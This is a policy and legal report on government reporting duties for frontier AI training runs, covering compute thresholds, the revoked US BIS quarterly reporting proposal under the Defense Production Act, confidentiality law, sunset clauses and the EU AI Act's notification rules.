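# Government reporting requirements for frontier AI training runs: legal authority, confidentiality, sunset clauses and voluntary participation

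## What governments ask AI developers to report, and why

Governments in the United States and Europe have begun asking the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to report how much computing power they use to train a model, what the trained model can do, and how well they protect it from theft. Companies are legally required to answer some of these requests and can choose whether to answer others. The requests apply to few companies, because frontier developers train models at or near the largest scale yet attempted, which can cost more than $100 million per model.

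Training is a long computation on thousands of specialised chips that adjusts a model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to fit a large body of data. A training run is one planned computation of this kind. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and the total for a model is its training compute. Several reporting rules set thresholds based on that total. A US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes "systemic risk", its term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company developing such a model must notify the Commission.

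### Why a government may not know about a training run

A data centre big enough for frontier training is hard to hide, since it fills large buildings and draws a great deal of power, but what it is used for is easier to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that public information gives only a rough picture. It can show which companies and countries own many chips, but most AI development takes place on chips that the developer rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google and operates remotely, so the chips' owner and the model's developer are different firms. The cloud provider knows how many chip-hours it has sold, because it bills for them, but may know little about what the customer did with them. Developers' own publications often omit the amount of compute used.

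Before the recent reporting rules, governments learned of new leading models when a company announced them or chose to give notice (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). A frontier training run takes months, so a government that first hears of a model on release day has lost months it could have used to prepare.

The most immediate use of the information is to prepare for new models. If a coming model is likely to be good at finding flaws in software, the agencies that protect power grids and hospitals want to repair those flaws before attackers can use it. Advance notice also helps a government testing body with few staff and little time decide which models to examine and when. Over a longer period, actual compute figures would let officials check forecasts of AI progress that now rest partly on outside researchers' estimates. Sastry and colleagues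 compare such forecasts to the scenarios that climate scientists build for governments. Rules written without this information can also overlook important technology. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the broad models on which chatbots run.

Collecting this information also creates a security risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding reports from every leading developer would be a uniquely attractive target for commercial and state espionage, and that even one official moving to a competing firm could take valuable knowledge with them. If the reports are badly protected, leaks could spread the capabilities that governments are trying to monitor.

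### The choices in every scheme

Whoever drafts a reporting scheme, voluntary or compulsory, has to settle nine matters.

| Choice | Question to settle | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Which organisations fall under the scheme? | Model developers, cloud providers, owners of large chip clusters |
| Trigger | Which fact starts the duty? | Compute above a set line, a test result, an incident, a letter from an agency |
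| Content | What goes into the report? | Planned compute, test results, security measures, accidents |
| Timing | When is the report due? | Before the run, every quarter, within days of an incident |
| Recipient | Who reads it? | One agency, several agencies, the public |
| Legal authority | What entitles the government to ask? | A new statute, an older power to survey industry, or consent alone |
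| Protection of secrets | What may the recipient disclose or do with it? | Exemption from public-records law, restricted access, limits on use |
| Duration | How long does the scheme last? | A single answer, a fixed term, until repeal |
| Penalty | What follows from silence or a false answer? | A fine, a court order, bad publicity, nothing |

Three terms from the lower half of the table recur in almost every scheme. Confidential business information is commercial information, including trade secrets, that a company keeps private and that a government may be required to protect. For an AI developer, this includes the design of an unreleased model and the size of the next run, which could reveal the company's plans to a rival. A use limitation restricts what officials themselves may do with the information, which confidentiality alone does not. For example, it may bar them from using the information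 as evidence against the company that supplied it. Such a rule may encourage companies to answer more frankly, but it makes enforcement harder. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a review but leaves companies unsure whether the legal protection for their information will outlast the duty to hand it over.

Governments can collect information through a one-off data request or a standing reporting duty. Developers answer a one-off request once, by a set date. It is quick to issue and suits a government that wants to understand an industry at a given moment, but it will not reveal a training run that begins a month later. Under a standing duty, developers report at fixed intervals or after each triggering event. Officials can compare these reports over time if the definitions stay the same, but developers must keep staff to write them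 and governments must keep staff to read them.

Who receives a report matters as much. A report to government can cover planned training runs and known security weaknesses because the company does not expect competitors or criminals to see it, but the public has to trust that someone competent reads it. Publication lets outside researchers test a company's claims against each other and against the model itself, so companies publish only what they are willing to let everyone know. A government that wants both kinds of scrutiny needs confidential reports as well as published ones.

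### Counting training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens matches the Commission's own examples. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

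In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) lists this architecture-based approach beside a hardware-based one, which estimates compute from the number of chips, their peak speed, the hours they ran and the share of peak speed they reached. In another of the Commission's examples, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip used a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That works out at about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, roughly half the H100's rated peak.

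A hypothetical model has 5 × 10^11 (500 billion) parameters and 3 × 10^13 (30 trillion) training tokens. Multiplying their product by six gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10 percent below a 10^26 threshold. The developer then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

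Whether the company has to report depends on whether the second stage counts toward the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first and largest stage, and leave out test runs and later stages. Counted that way, the invented model stays below the threshold. The EU's AI Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and by that measure the model would exceed a 10^26 threshold. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, and the model's second stage would have fallen below it.

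Other definitions change the compute total further. Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the invented model used a fifth of them, its pre-training would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a form that asked only for "parameters" would lead to a figure five times too high. A company that estimates compute from its hardware, and assumes its chips ran at 50 percent of peak when they ran at 56 percent, will report 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that crossed 10^26. The date when the duty begins also matters. A developer that decides on the reinforcement learning only after seeing the pre-trained model could not have given notice before the run started, because it did not yet plan to exceed the threshold.

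### Compute as a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets closer scrutiny. It adds that a useful threshold is a compromise between what policymakers care about and what can be measured. The number of arithmetic operations used in training serves as a proxy for dangerous abilities, which are much harder to measure.

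Pistillo and colleagues make the fullest case for using training compute as a substitute for measured ability. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a developer cannot cut it sharply without losing performance. Compute is a number that can be compared across different hardware. Developers have to budget for it, so they know the amount before training begins, whereas they can test the model's ability only afterwards. Tests also differ between laboratories, small changes in the wording of a question alter the score, and a developer that wanted to escape regulation could train a model to do badly on the relevant test. Finally, compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a special exemption.

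One objection to a fixed compute threshold is that it becomes outdated. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, so each year more developers cross a threshold meant for a few. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) put the number of models above the European threshold at around 20. Better algorithms also let later developers reach the same capability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. The usual response is to let an agency revise the number, as the AI Act does. Some scholars would go further and adjust it automatically for efficiency, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed method.

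The harder objection concerns compute used when the model is running. A model can produce many answers and choose the best, or reason at length before replying, and both improve results without further training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. The figures are illustrative, not experimental, but other papers raise the same concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as a proxy that became unreliable as reinforcement learning and compute at use grew more important. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that the European threshold may not capture the real source of a reasoning model's abilities, unless lawyers stretch the phrase about cumulative training compute quite far.

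Counting reinforcement learning, as in the invented example, solves part of this problem. For the rest, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute used to run the model, a measure it describes as imperfect. This measure would also lose the trigger's main advantage, that developers can apply it before training, because they don't know then how much compute customers will later use to run the model. Monitoring use directly, query by query, also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that counting training runs does not, as Ansari acknowledges.

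Training compute is also only loosely linked to harm. A small model specialised in biology could help to design a pathogen even if it was trained with a tiny fraction of frontier compute. To address this, the 2023 US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data, and the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below its threshold if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

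These objections are stronger against using compute to decide which models are safe than against using it to decide who must file a report. A company that is required to report unnecessarily has to send in figures it mostly already has. Missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold is a more serious mistake, so the rule needs a second trigger for reporting, such as designation by an agency or a test result. Pistillo and colleagues regard the threshold as a filter that leads to further scrutiny, and Ansari, who is far more critical, still keeps it as a first screen.

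### Responsible reporting: what to tell, and to whom

A trigger determines which companies should report, but not what they should report. A 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, sorts the information into three groups and specifies who should receive each. Details of development and deployment, including current and upcoming training runs, compute, data and training methods, go only to government. Evidence of risks and harms, including test results, signs of dangerous abilities, accidents and "near misses" that caused no harm, goes to government, other participating developers and independent experts. Descriptions of safeguards and internal controls go to the same recipients as the evidence of risks and harms. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap, since a new technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard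 and a commercial secret.

Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. This reciprocity would give companies a reason to join and stop outsiders from benefiting for free. The versions sent to competitors could omit the reporting company's name to protect its reputation, though readers might guess it from the tests described. Each developer in a voluntary scheme could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages for participating honestly.

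The paper warns that a duty to disclose test results may lead a company to test less, and that an honest report may become evidence in a lawsuit. For a compulsory scheme, it therefore suggests a safe harbour, which shields companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. The scheme would also include penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. The paper leaves open whether reports should be due on a fixed schedule or when a model reaches a certain level of ability or risk.

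Later laws have adopted reporting from developers to government much more readily than information sharing among developers. The European Union requires notification, and California and New York have passed laws on reporting safety incidents, but none of the three makes a company's access to its rivals' safety information depend on sharing its own. Verification of reported compute has also lagged. Pistillo and colleagues point out that cloud providers' billing records could in principle confirm a developer's compute figure. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found that none had an independent technical means of verifying that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

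## The United States' quarterly reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

In January 2024 the US government required companies it had identified as building the most powerful AI models to answer a confidential survey about their work. Later that year it proposed making such companies report every quarter, but the proposal never took effect. Both steps were taken under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies, but an agency needs authority from a statute to impose duties on companies. For reporting, the order therefore relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence.

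Section 4.2 of the order told the Commerce Department to require continuing reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Deciding whether a model fits that definition takes test results and judgement, so the order also set provisional compute thresholds. The section also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

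### The survey of January 2024

Commerce had 90 days to begin and gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls and industrial surveys. BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. The main public record of the survey is *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a later notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules. In it, BIS wrote that it had surveyed companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" dual-use foundation models and had collected information responsive to section 4.2.

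That section listed four subjects:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owned and held the model weights (its trained parameters), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about them;
- anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security.

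BIS did not name the recipients in the notice, give the number of replies or summarise the findings. It referred to companies that had completed the survey, so at least some answered. It also judged that "all or virtually all models in use" were below the order's compute threshold. The replies can therefore have described few, if any, finished training runs above the threshold, and most of what BIS learned must have concerned plans, security and tests on smaller models.

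The test results were probably hard to compare. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported three days after the survey went out that companies had agreed on categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Two developers could both truthfully report testing for biological weapons risks when one had spent a week on expert testing and the other an afternoon on a questionnaire. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), its announcement of the rule that was meant to follow.

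### What the proposed rule required

BIS published the proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and took comments for a month. The rule would have replaced the one-off survey with a continuing duty to report for any "covered U.S. person", which meant US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. The proposal did not exempt universities or research centres, but it did not cover foreign companies training abroad.

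A training run of more than 10^26 operations triggered the reporting duty. So did acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training and internal network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The order had a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and BIS left those models to a separate survey.

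| Event | What the company would have to do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A covered activity in the quarter, or a plan for one within six months | Notify BIS by email | By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January |
| BIS sends questions | Answer all of them | 30 days |
| BIS finds a filing incomplete | Correct and resubmit it | 14 days |
| BIS asks for clarification | Reply | 7 days, or longer on request |
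| The company has nothing more to report | Affirm this every quarter | Seven quarters in a row |

A company that notified BIS in April and then did nothing reportable would send seven quarterly affirmations, the first that July and the last in January, 21 months after the original notice. Failing to email one would be a breach, so BIS would not have to guess whether silence meant inactivity. After the seventh, the company could stop writing until it again had something to report.

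The email would contain little. BIS would learn the substance from companies' answers to its follow-up questions. These questions had to address the order's four subjects but "may not be limited to" them. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) interpreted this as an extremely broad and flexible power to gather information. BIS could have updated its questions as the technology changed without writing a new rule, but companies could not have known from the rule what they would have to disclose.

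The timetable allowed a developer to finish a large training run before the government heard of it. Suppose a developer has no large run planned on 15 April, decides on one five days later and trains the model during May. Its next notification would be due on 15 July, six weeks after the run ended, and its answers to BIS's questions in mid-August at the earliest. The six-month forecast works only for companies that plan that far ahead, although most have to at this scale because they must secure chips and electricity.

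BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and included both pre-training and later fine-tuning, but it did not state whether a company had to add together the compute used in each stage. The developer of the hypothetical model in the previous section would have to report if pre-training and reinforcement learning count as one run, but not if they count as two. The European rule avoids this problem by counting compute cumulatively. BIS did specify that one multiplication and one addition count as two operations.

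### How the two thresholds fit together

Chips never run at their theoretical maximum for long, because they wait for data and for each other. For a large run, 40 percent of peak speed is a reasonable assumption. A cluster exactly at the threshold would then need

**10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20 per second) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days**

to train a model exactly at the other threshold. In the 91 days between two notification dates it could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, enough for three such models one after another.

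Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at their peak speed for 16-bit numbers. Each chip is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so about 50,000 would be enough. BIS's proposed rule did not specify a precision, so an owner of 60,000 chips could have argued either way about whether it had to report.

A cluster below the threshold can still train a reportable model, but it takes longer. A cluster half the threshold size would need about 58 days. Its owner would not have had to report the hardware, though the developer would still have had to report the run. BIS would therefore have learned from cluster reports where very large runs could happen quickly, but not every site where they could happen. The reports would also have been a partial check on developers, because many developers rent their chips, and the hardware and training reports for one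 project would often have come from different companies. If cloud providers had reported several new clusters above the threshold and no developer had reported a large run, BIS would have had a reason to ask how the chips were being used.

BIS's proposed rule changed the order's definition of a cluster. The order covered machines in a single data centre with links above 100 gigabits per second. The proposed rule raised the threshold to 300 gigabits per second, which excluded clusters with slower links, and dropped the single-site condition, which brought in clusters spread over several buildings if the links between them were fast enough.

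BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected the number to grow and intended to update the thresholds, which might slow that growth. It estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allows it

BIS based the rule on section 705 of the DPA, which lets the president obtain information from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This includes information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. An older order, Executive Order 13603, delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

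BIS justified applying the Act to AI by arguing that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products and will want to use the most powerful models. On this reasoning, the government needs to know which American companies can supply such models and whether it should encourage more of them. It also needs test results and security details, because it cannot rely on a model that fails unpredictably or that an enemy can disable. Adversaries may use the same models to make weapons, so the government needs to know about dangerous abilities in time to pay for countermeasures. The Act's definition of "national defense" supports each of these arguments, since it covers energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production.

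Critics answered that this turns a wartime production law into a general power to watch private industry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group whose comment Bullock treats as representative, called the DPA an "emergency" statute that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes without a direct link to defence production. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had already objected that peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have made the Act a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. His main target is subsidies to favoured industries rather than surveys, but he also criticises the ever wider definition of national defence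 that BIS relied on.

The White House gave the critics some support. When the survey went out, Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". That is a consumer-protection aim, which section 705 does not mention. Eight months later, BIS justified much the same questions by citing the needs of the defence industry. *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, noted the change of emphasis and said the references to national security "may have a practical basis", because the survey power comes from the DPA.

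Bullock replies to the critics that nothing in the DPA confines it to emergencies or requires a survey to end. Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defence, and presidents have used the DPA to supply California with natural gas in the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to stop Chinese companies from buying into American chipmakers. He also quotes James Baker, a former federal judge, who predicted in 2021 that using section 705 on AI companies would cause controversy but considered the section "clearly written" and its authority strong.

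The California and chipmaker examples show how broadly "national defense" can be read, but they are weaker evidence than the rest of this reply because both rest on parts of the DPA other than section 705. As Bullock acknowledges, governments have used section 705 mostly for one-off assessments of an industry, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994. More recently, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed how far critical American industries depend on older types of chip made by Chinese companies. That survey had a defined question and followed from a report that Congress had ordered. An AI survey with no end date and changeable questions was new. The wording of section 705 still supports BIS, because it lets the president "require such reports and the keeping of such records" and mentions industry studies only as one thing the power includes. On that reading, a quarterly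 duty is lawful as long as the answers serve the Act's purposes. Questions about computing capacity, theft of weights and military reliability easily meet that condition, while the open-ended request for "other information" on safety meets it less clearly.

No court decided the matter. Developers were the likely plaintiffs, and those that commented, including Anthropic and OpenAI, did not object in principle to compulsory reporting. A judge hearing such a case today would have to interpret section 705 independently, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes.

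The penalties were weak for companies of this size. Wilful refusal to answer is a crime that carries a maximum fine of $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be 0.01 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, so deterrence would have depended mostly on the threat of prison and the publicity of a prosecution. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would raise the maximum fine to $100,000, still only 0.1 percent of that cost. Section 705 also allows the government to inspect books and premises and to take sworn testimony. BIS could have used these powers to check reported compute against electricity bills or usage records, but its proposed rule included no inspection programme.

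### How the law would have protected the answers

A notification alone would have revealed that a company planned a training run above 10^26 operations within six months, which would have been useful to competitors. BIS described the information as extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but its draft rule had companies send the notification to an ordinary email address.

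The main protection against deliberate disclosure was section 705(d) of the DPA, which bars the government from publishing or disclosing confidential information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. An official who wilfully violates this ban faces the same $10,000 maximum fine as a company that refuses to answer. BIS promised to treat everything submitted under the rule as confidential. However, section 705(d) restricts only disclosure, so it did not stop officials from using a company's answers to decide whether to regulate it more strictly. According to Bullock, OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI.

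Outsiders could have requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which opens federal records to the public with exemptions, including Exemption 4 for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. From 1974, if an agency had compelled a company to provide information, most courts let the agency withhold it only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. From 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., made it easier for agencies to withhold information that companies had volunteered.

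The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store in the country earned from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

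Developers' reports to BIS would fit this definition well. A company that keeps the size of its next training run private and reports it to BIS under a rule that promises confidentiality meets both conditions. If the company publishes the figure when it releases the model, the figure loses its protection, but unpublished test results do not. Protection remains somewhat uncertain because a 2016 amendment to FOIA allows an agency to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Since *Argus Leader*, courts have disagreed about how much harm an agency must show to withhold business information.

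FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records, but the requirement to withhold confidential business data comes from the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that applies to all federal employees. An official who discloses such data without legal authority can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and dismissed. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under this statute directly, but can ask a court to block an unlawful release. Neither law expires, so both would still apply if the DPA lapsed. None of these laws protects against theft by a foreign intelligence service, the danger Sastry and colleagues had raised about any central store of developers' reports.

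### What commenters wanted to change

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, argued that quarterly reports were too much work and that annual ones would be enough. It divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours by 15 companies and concluded that BIS expected each to spend at most 333 hours a year. But if the total is fixed, 333 hours is the least each company would spend, because fewer companies would mean more hours for each, such as 1,000 with only five companies.

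The Chamber's broader point, that BIS had underestimated the work, is believable, because answering would involve the teams that run the hardware, train the models, test them, forecast customers' demand for compute and give legal advice. But the Chamber's evidence is an informal survey of its members, and it gave no estimate of its own. Even if the work took ten times as long as BIS estimated, each of 15 companies would need fewer than two full-time employees to do it, which is a modest cost for a firm that can afford a training run of this size.

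Under annual reporting, the government's loss of information would have outweighed the work saved for companies. A cluster at the threshold could train twelve models of 10^26 operations one after another in a year, and because each report would forecast only six months, it would omit half the year. Anthropic's request for two reports a year fits the rule better because two six-month forecasts cover the whole year. Quarterly filing makes companies forecast most periods twice, which mainly helps to catch changes of plan.

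The Chamber was also right that the cluster rule did not make clear whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The trigger in the regulation was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which suggests that one report is enough, but in the explanatory text BIS also referred to anyone who possesses one. BIS could not grant the Chamber's last request, an exemption from FOIA, because only Congress can create one. Section 705(d) and Exemption 4 already provided most of the protection the Chamber wanted.

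The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* supported collecting data on the industry but recommended that BIS choose companies by their models' performance. It argued, as other critics of compute thresholds did, that an efficient model could be more dangerous than a larger one, and it cited draft guidelines from another part of the Commerce Department that assessed risk by capability. But BIS wanted notice up to six months before a run, when there is no model to test, so a performance threshold could only have supplemented the compute threshold.

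The Center also warned that open-source projects could not easily report who owned and possessed the weights, because they have many informal contributors and no clear owner. BIS's definition of a company did include "any other organized group of persons". But a run above 10^26 operations costs more than informal groups can afford, and volunteers who later adapt a published model use far less compute. Any open model above the threshold would almost certainly come from a large company with a legal department. The Center's objection is stronger for the period after release. Once the weights are on the internet, no one can usefully answer who possesses them, so BIS could sensibly have limited that question to the period before publication.

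*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a stricter rule that would make companies report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovery. The proposed timetable was slow. A developer that found such an ability on 16 July could wait until 15 October for its next notification and until mid-November to answer BIS's questions, about four months in all. The Institute's definition is less convincing, because it counts an ability as unforeseen only if the company could not reasonably have expected it from its planned activities. A developer that forecast every imaginable ability in its quarterly report would never have anything unforeseen to disclose. A list of specific abilities, each with a short deadline, would be harder to avoid.

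Chaudhry also asked for the raw data from red-team tests, including odd results that companies tend to leave out, and for anonymous profiles of the testers with their expertise and financial ties. Raw data can show dangerous results that an average hides, such as a model giving useful help with a weapon in two attempts out of a thousand. But the record of those two attempts might itself be a partial recipe, which BIS would have to guard. Where companies cannot share raw data, Chaudhry would accept the range and distribution of results. Asking only for these would have been safer as a general rule. The testers' profiles would be easy to provide and would help BIS tell a serious test from a superficial one.

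The Institute's remaining proposals were for checking what companies reported. It proposed a confidential channel for employees to tell BIS if their employer's report was misleading. BIS could have opened one without new legislation, but section 705 does not protect the employee from dismissal. The Institute also wanted a register of large collections of advanced chips. Chipmakers would report big sales and data centres would report the chips they held, so that BIS could compare the purchases with developers' filings. Section 705 applies to "any person", so it could plausibly support such a register, though many more companies than BIS's estimate of 15 would have had to report. Later, mechanisms in the chips would verify their location and use. BIS could not have required these mechanisms under section 705, which lets the government demand information from a manufacturer but not dictate a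 product's design.

### The revocation, and the survey power since

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to American AI. BIS never issued a final rule, though Bullock had expected it to adopt an amended version soon unless the next administration changed course. No company ever had to file a quarterly notification, and the January 2024 survey is the only collection of developers' answers that BIS described publicly.

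The revocation removed the instruction to collect information about AI, but it left in place section 705 and the older order that delegates the power to Commerce. The government could send developers another compulsory survey without a new law from Congress, as long as the DPA is in force.

It has become harder to predict whether section 705 of the Defense Production Act will be in force. Like most of the Act, it ends on a set date unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. When BIS proposed its rule, the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress missed that date, then passed a law in November extending the Act to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production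 Act* (2025). In December, the annual defence authorisation law extended it again, to 30 September 2026, according to the service's 2026 report of the same title.

Congress again passed a short extension before that date. The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) replaced 30 September with 11 December 2026, and President Trump signed the resulting stopgap law at the beginning of September. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) gives its end date as 11 December, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities the law extended. In late October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) still described the December deadline as something Congress had to deal with after the elections. Section 705 was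 therefore still in force then, with about six weeks left.

If the quarterly rule had existed in 2025, its 15 October notification date would have fallen during the Act's lapse, and it is uncertain what companies would have been required to do. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explained that agencies could not issue new contracts that put the government's orders ahead of other customers', but could arguably still place orders under existing ones. Section 705, unusually, gives the president the power to obtain information while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. The government could have cited this wording to demand the October filing. A company could have answered that the Act's expiry clause ends section 705 along with the provisions around it, since Congress left it off the short list of sections that do not expire.

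The House bill that would raise the fines would also extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

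## The European Union's notification duty and requests for information

The European Union has legally required companies to report their largest AI models since 2 August 2025. Lawmakers created this duty in the AI Act and set no expiry date for it, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to derive its authority from an older law, the Defense Production Act. Only the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It does so through its AI Office and has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

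The rules apply to "providers", meaning companies that develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and supply it in the EU under their own name. They apply wherever the company is based, so American and Chinese developers have the same duties as European ones, whereas BIS's proposal left out foreign companies training abroad. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. A developer that trains a very large model purely for its own research, with no plan to offer it in Europe, therefore appears to have no obligations to the Commission. However, the Commission treats a model as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others.

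### How the Commission learns of a large model

The Commission can receive information from developers in four ways.

| Route | Who must provide it | What the Commission receives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP | A compute estimate and the method behind it | Within two weeks |
| Technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones | Architecture, training process, data, compute, energy use | On request |
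| Incident report (Article 55) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay |
| Information request (Article 91) | Any provider of a general-purpose model | Whatever the Commission needs to assess compliance | By the date in the request |

Notification depends on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a model below the threshold that deserves the same treatment.

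The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it, so planned compute can trigger the duty. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, this is because training on this scale takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing resources in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell providers to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins.

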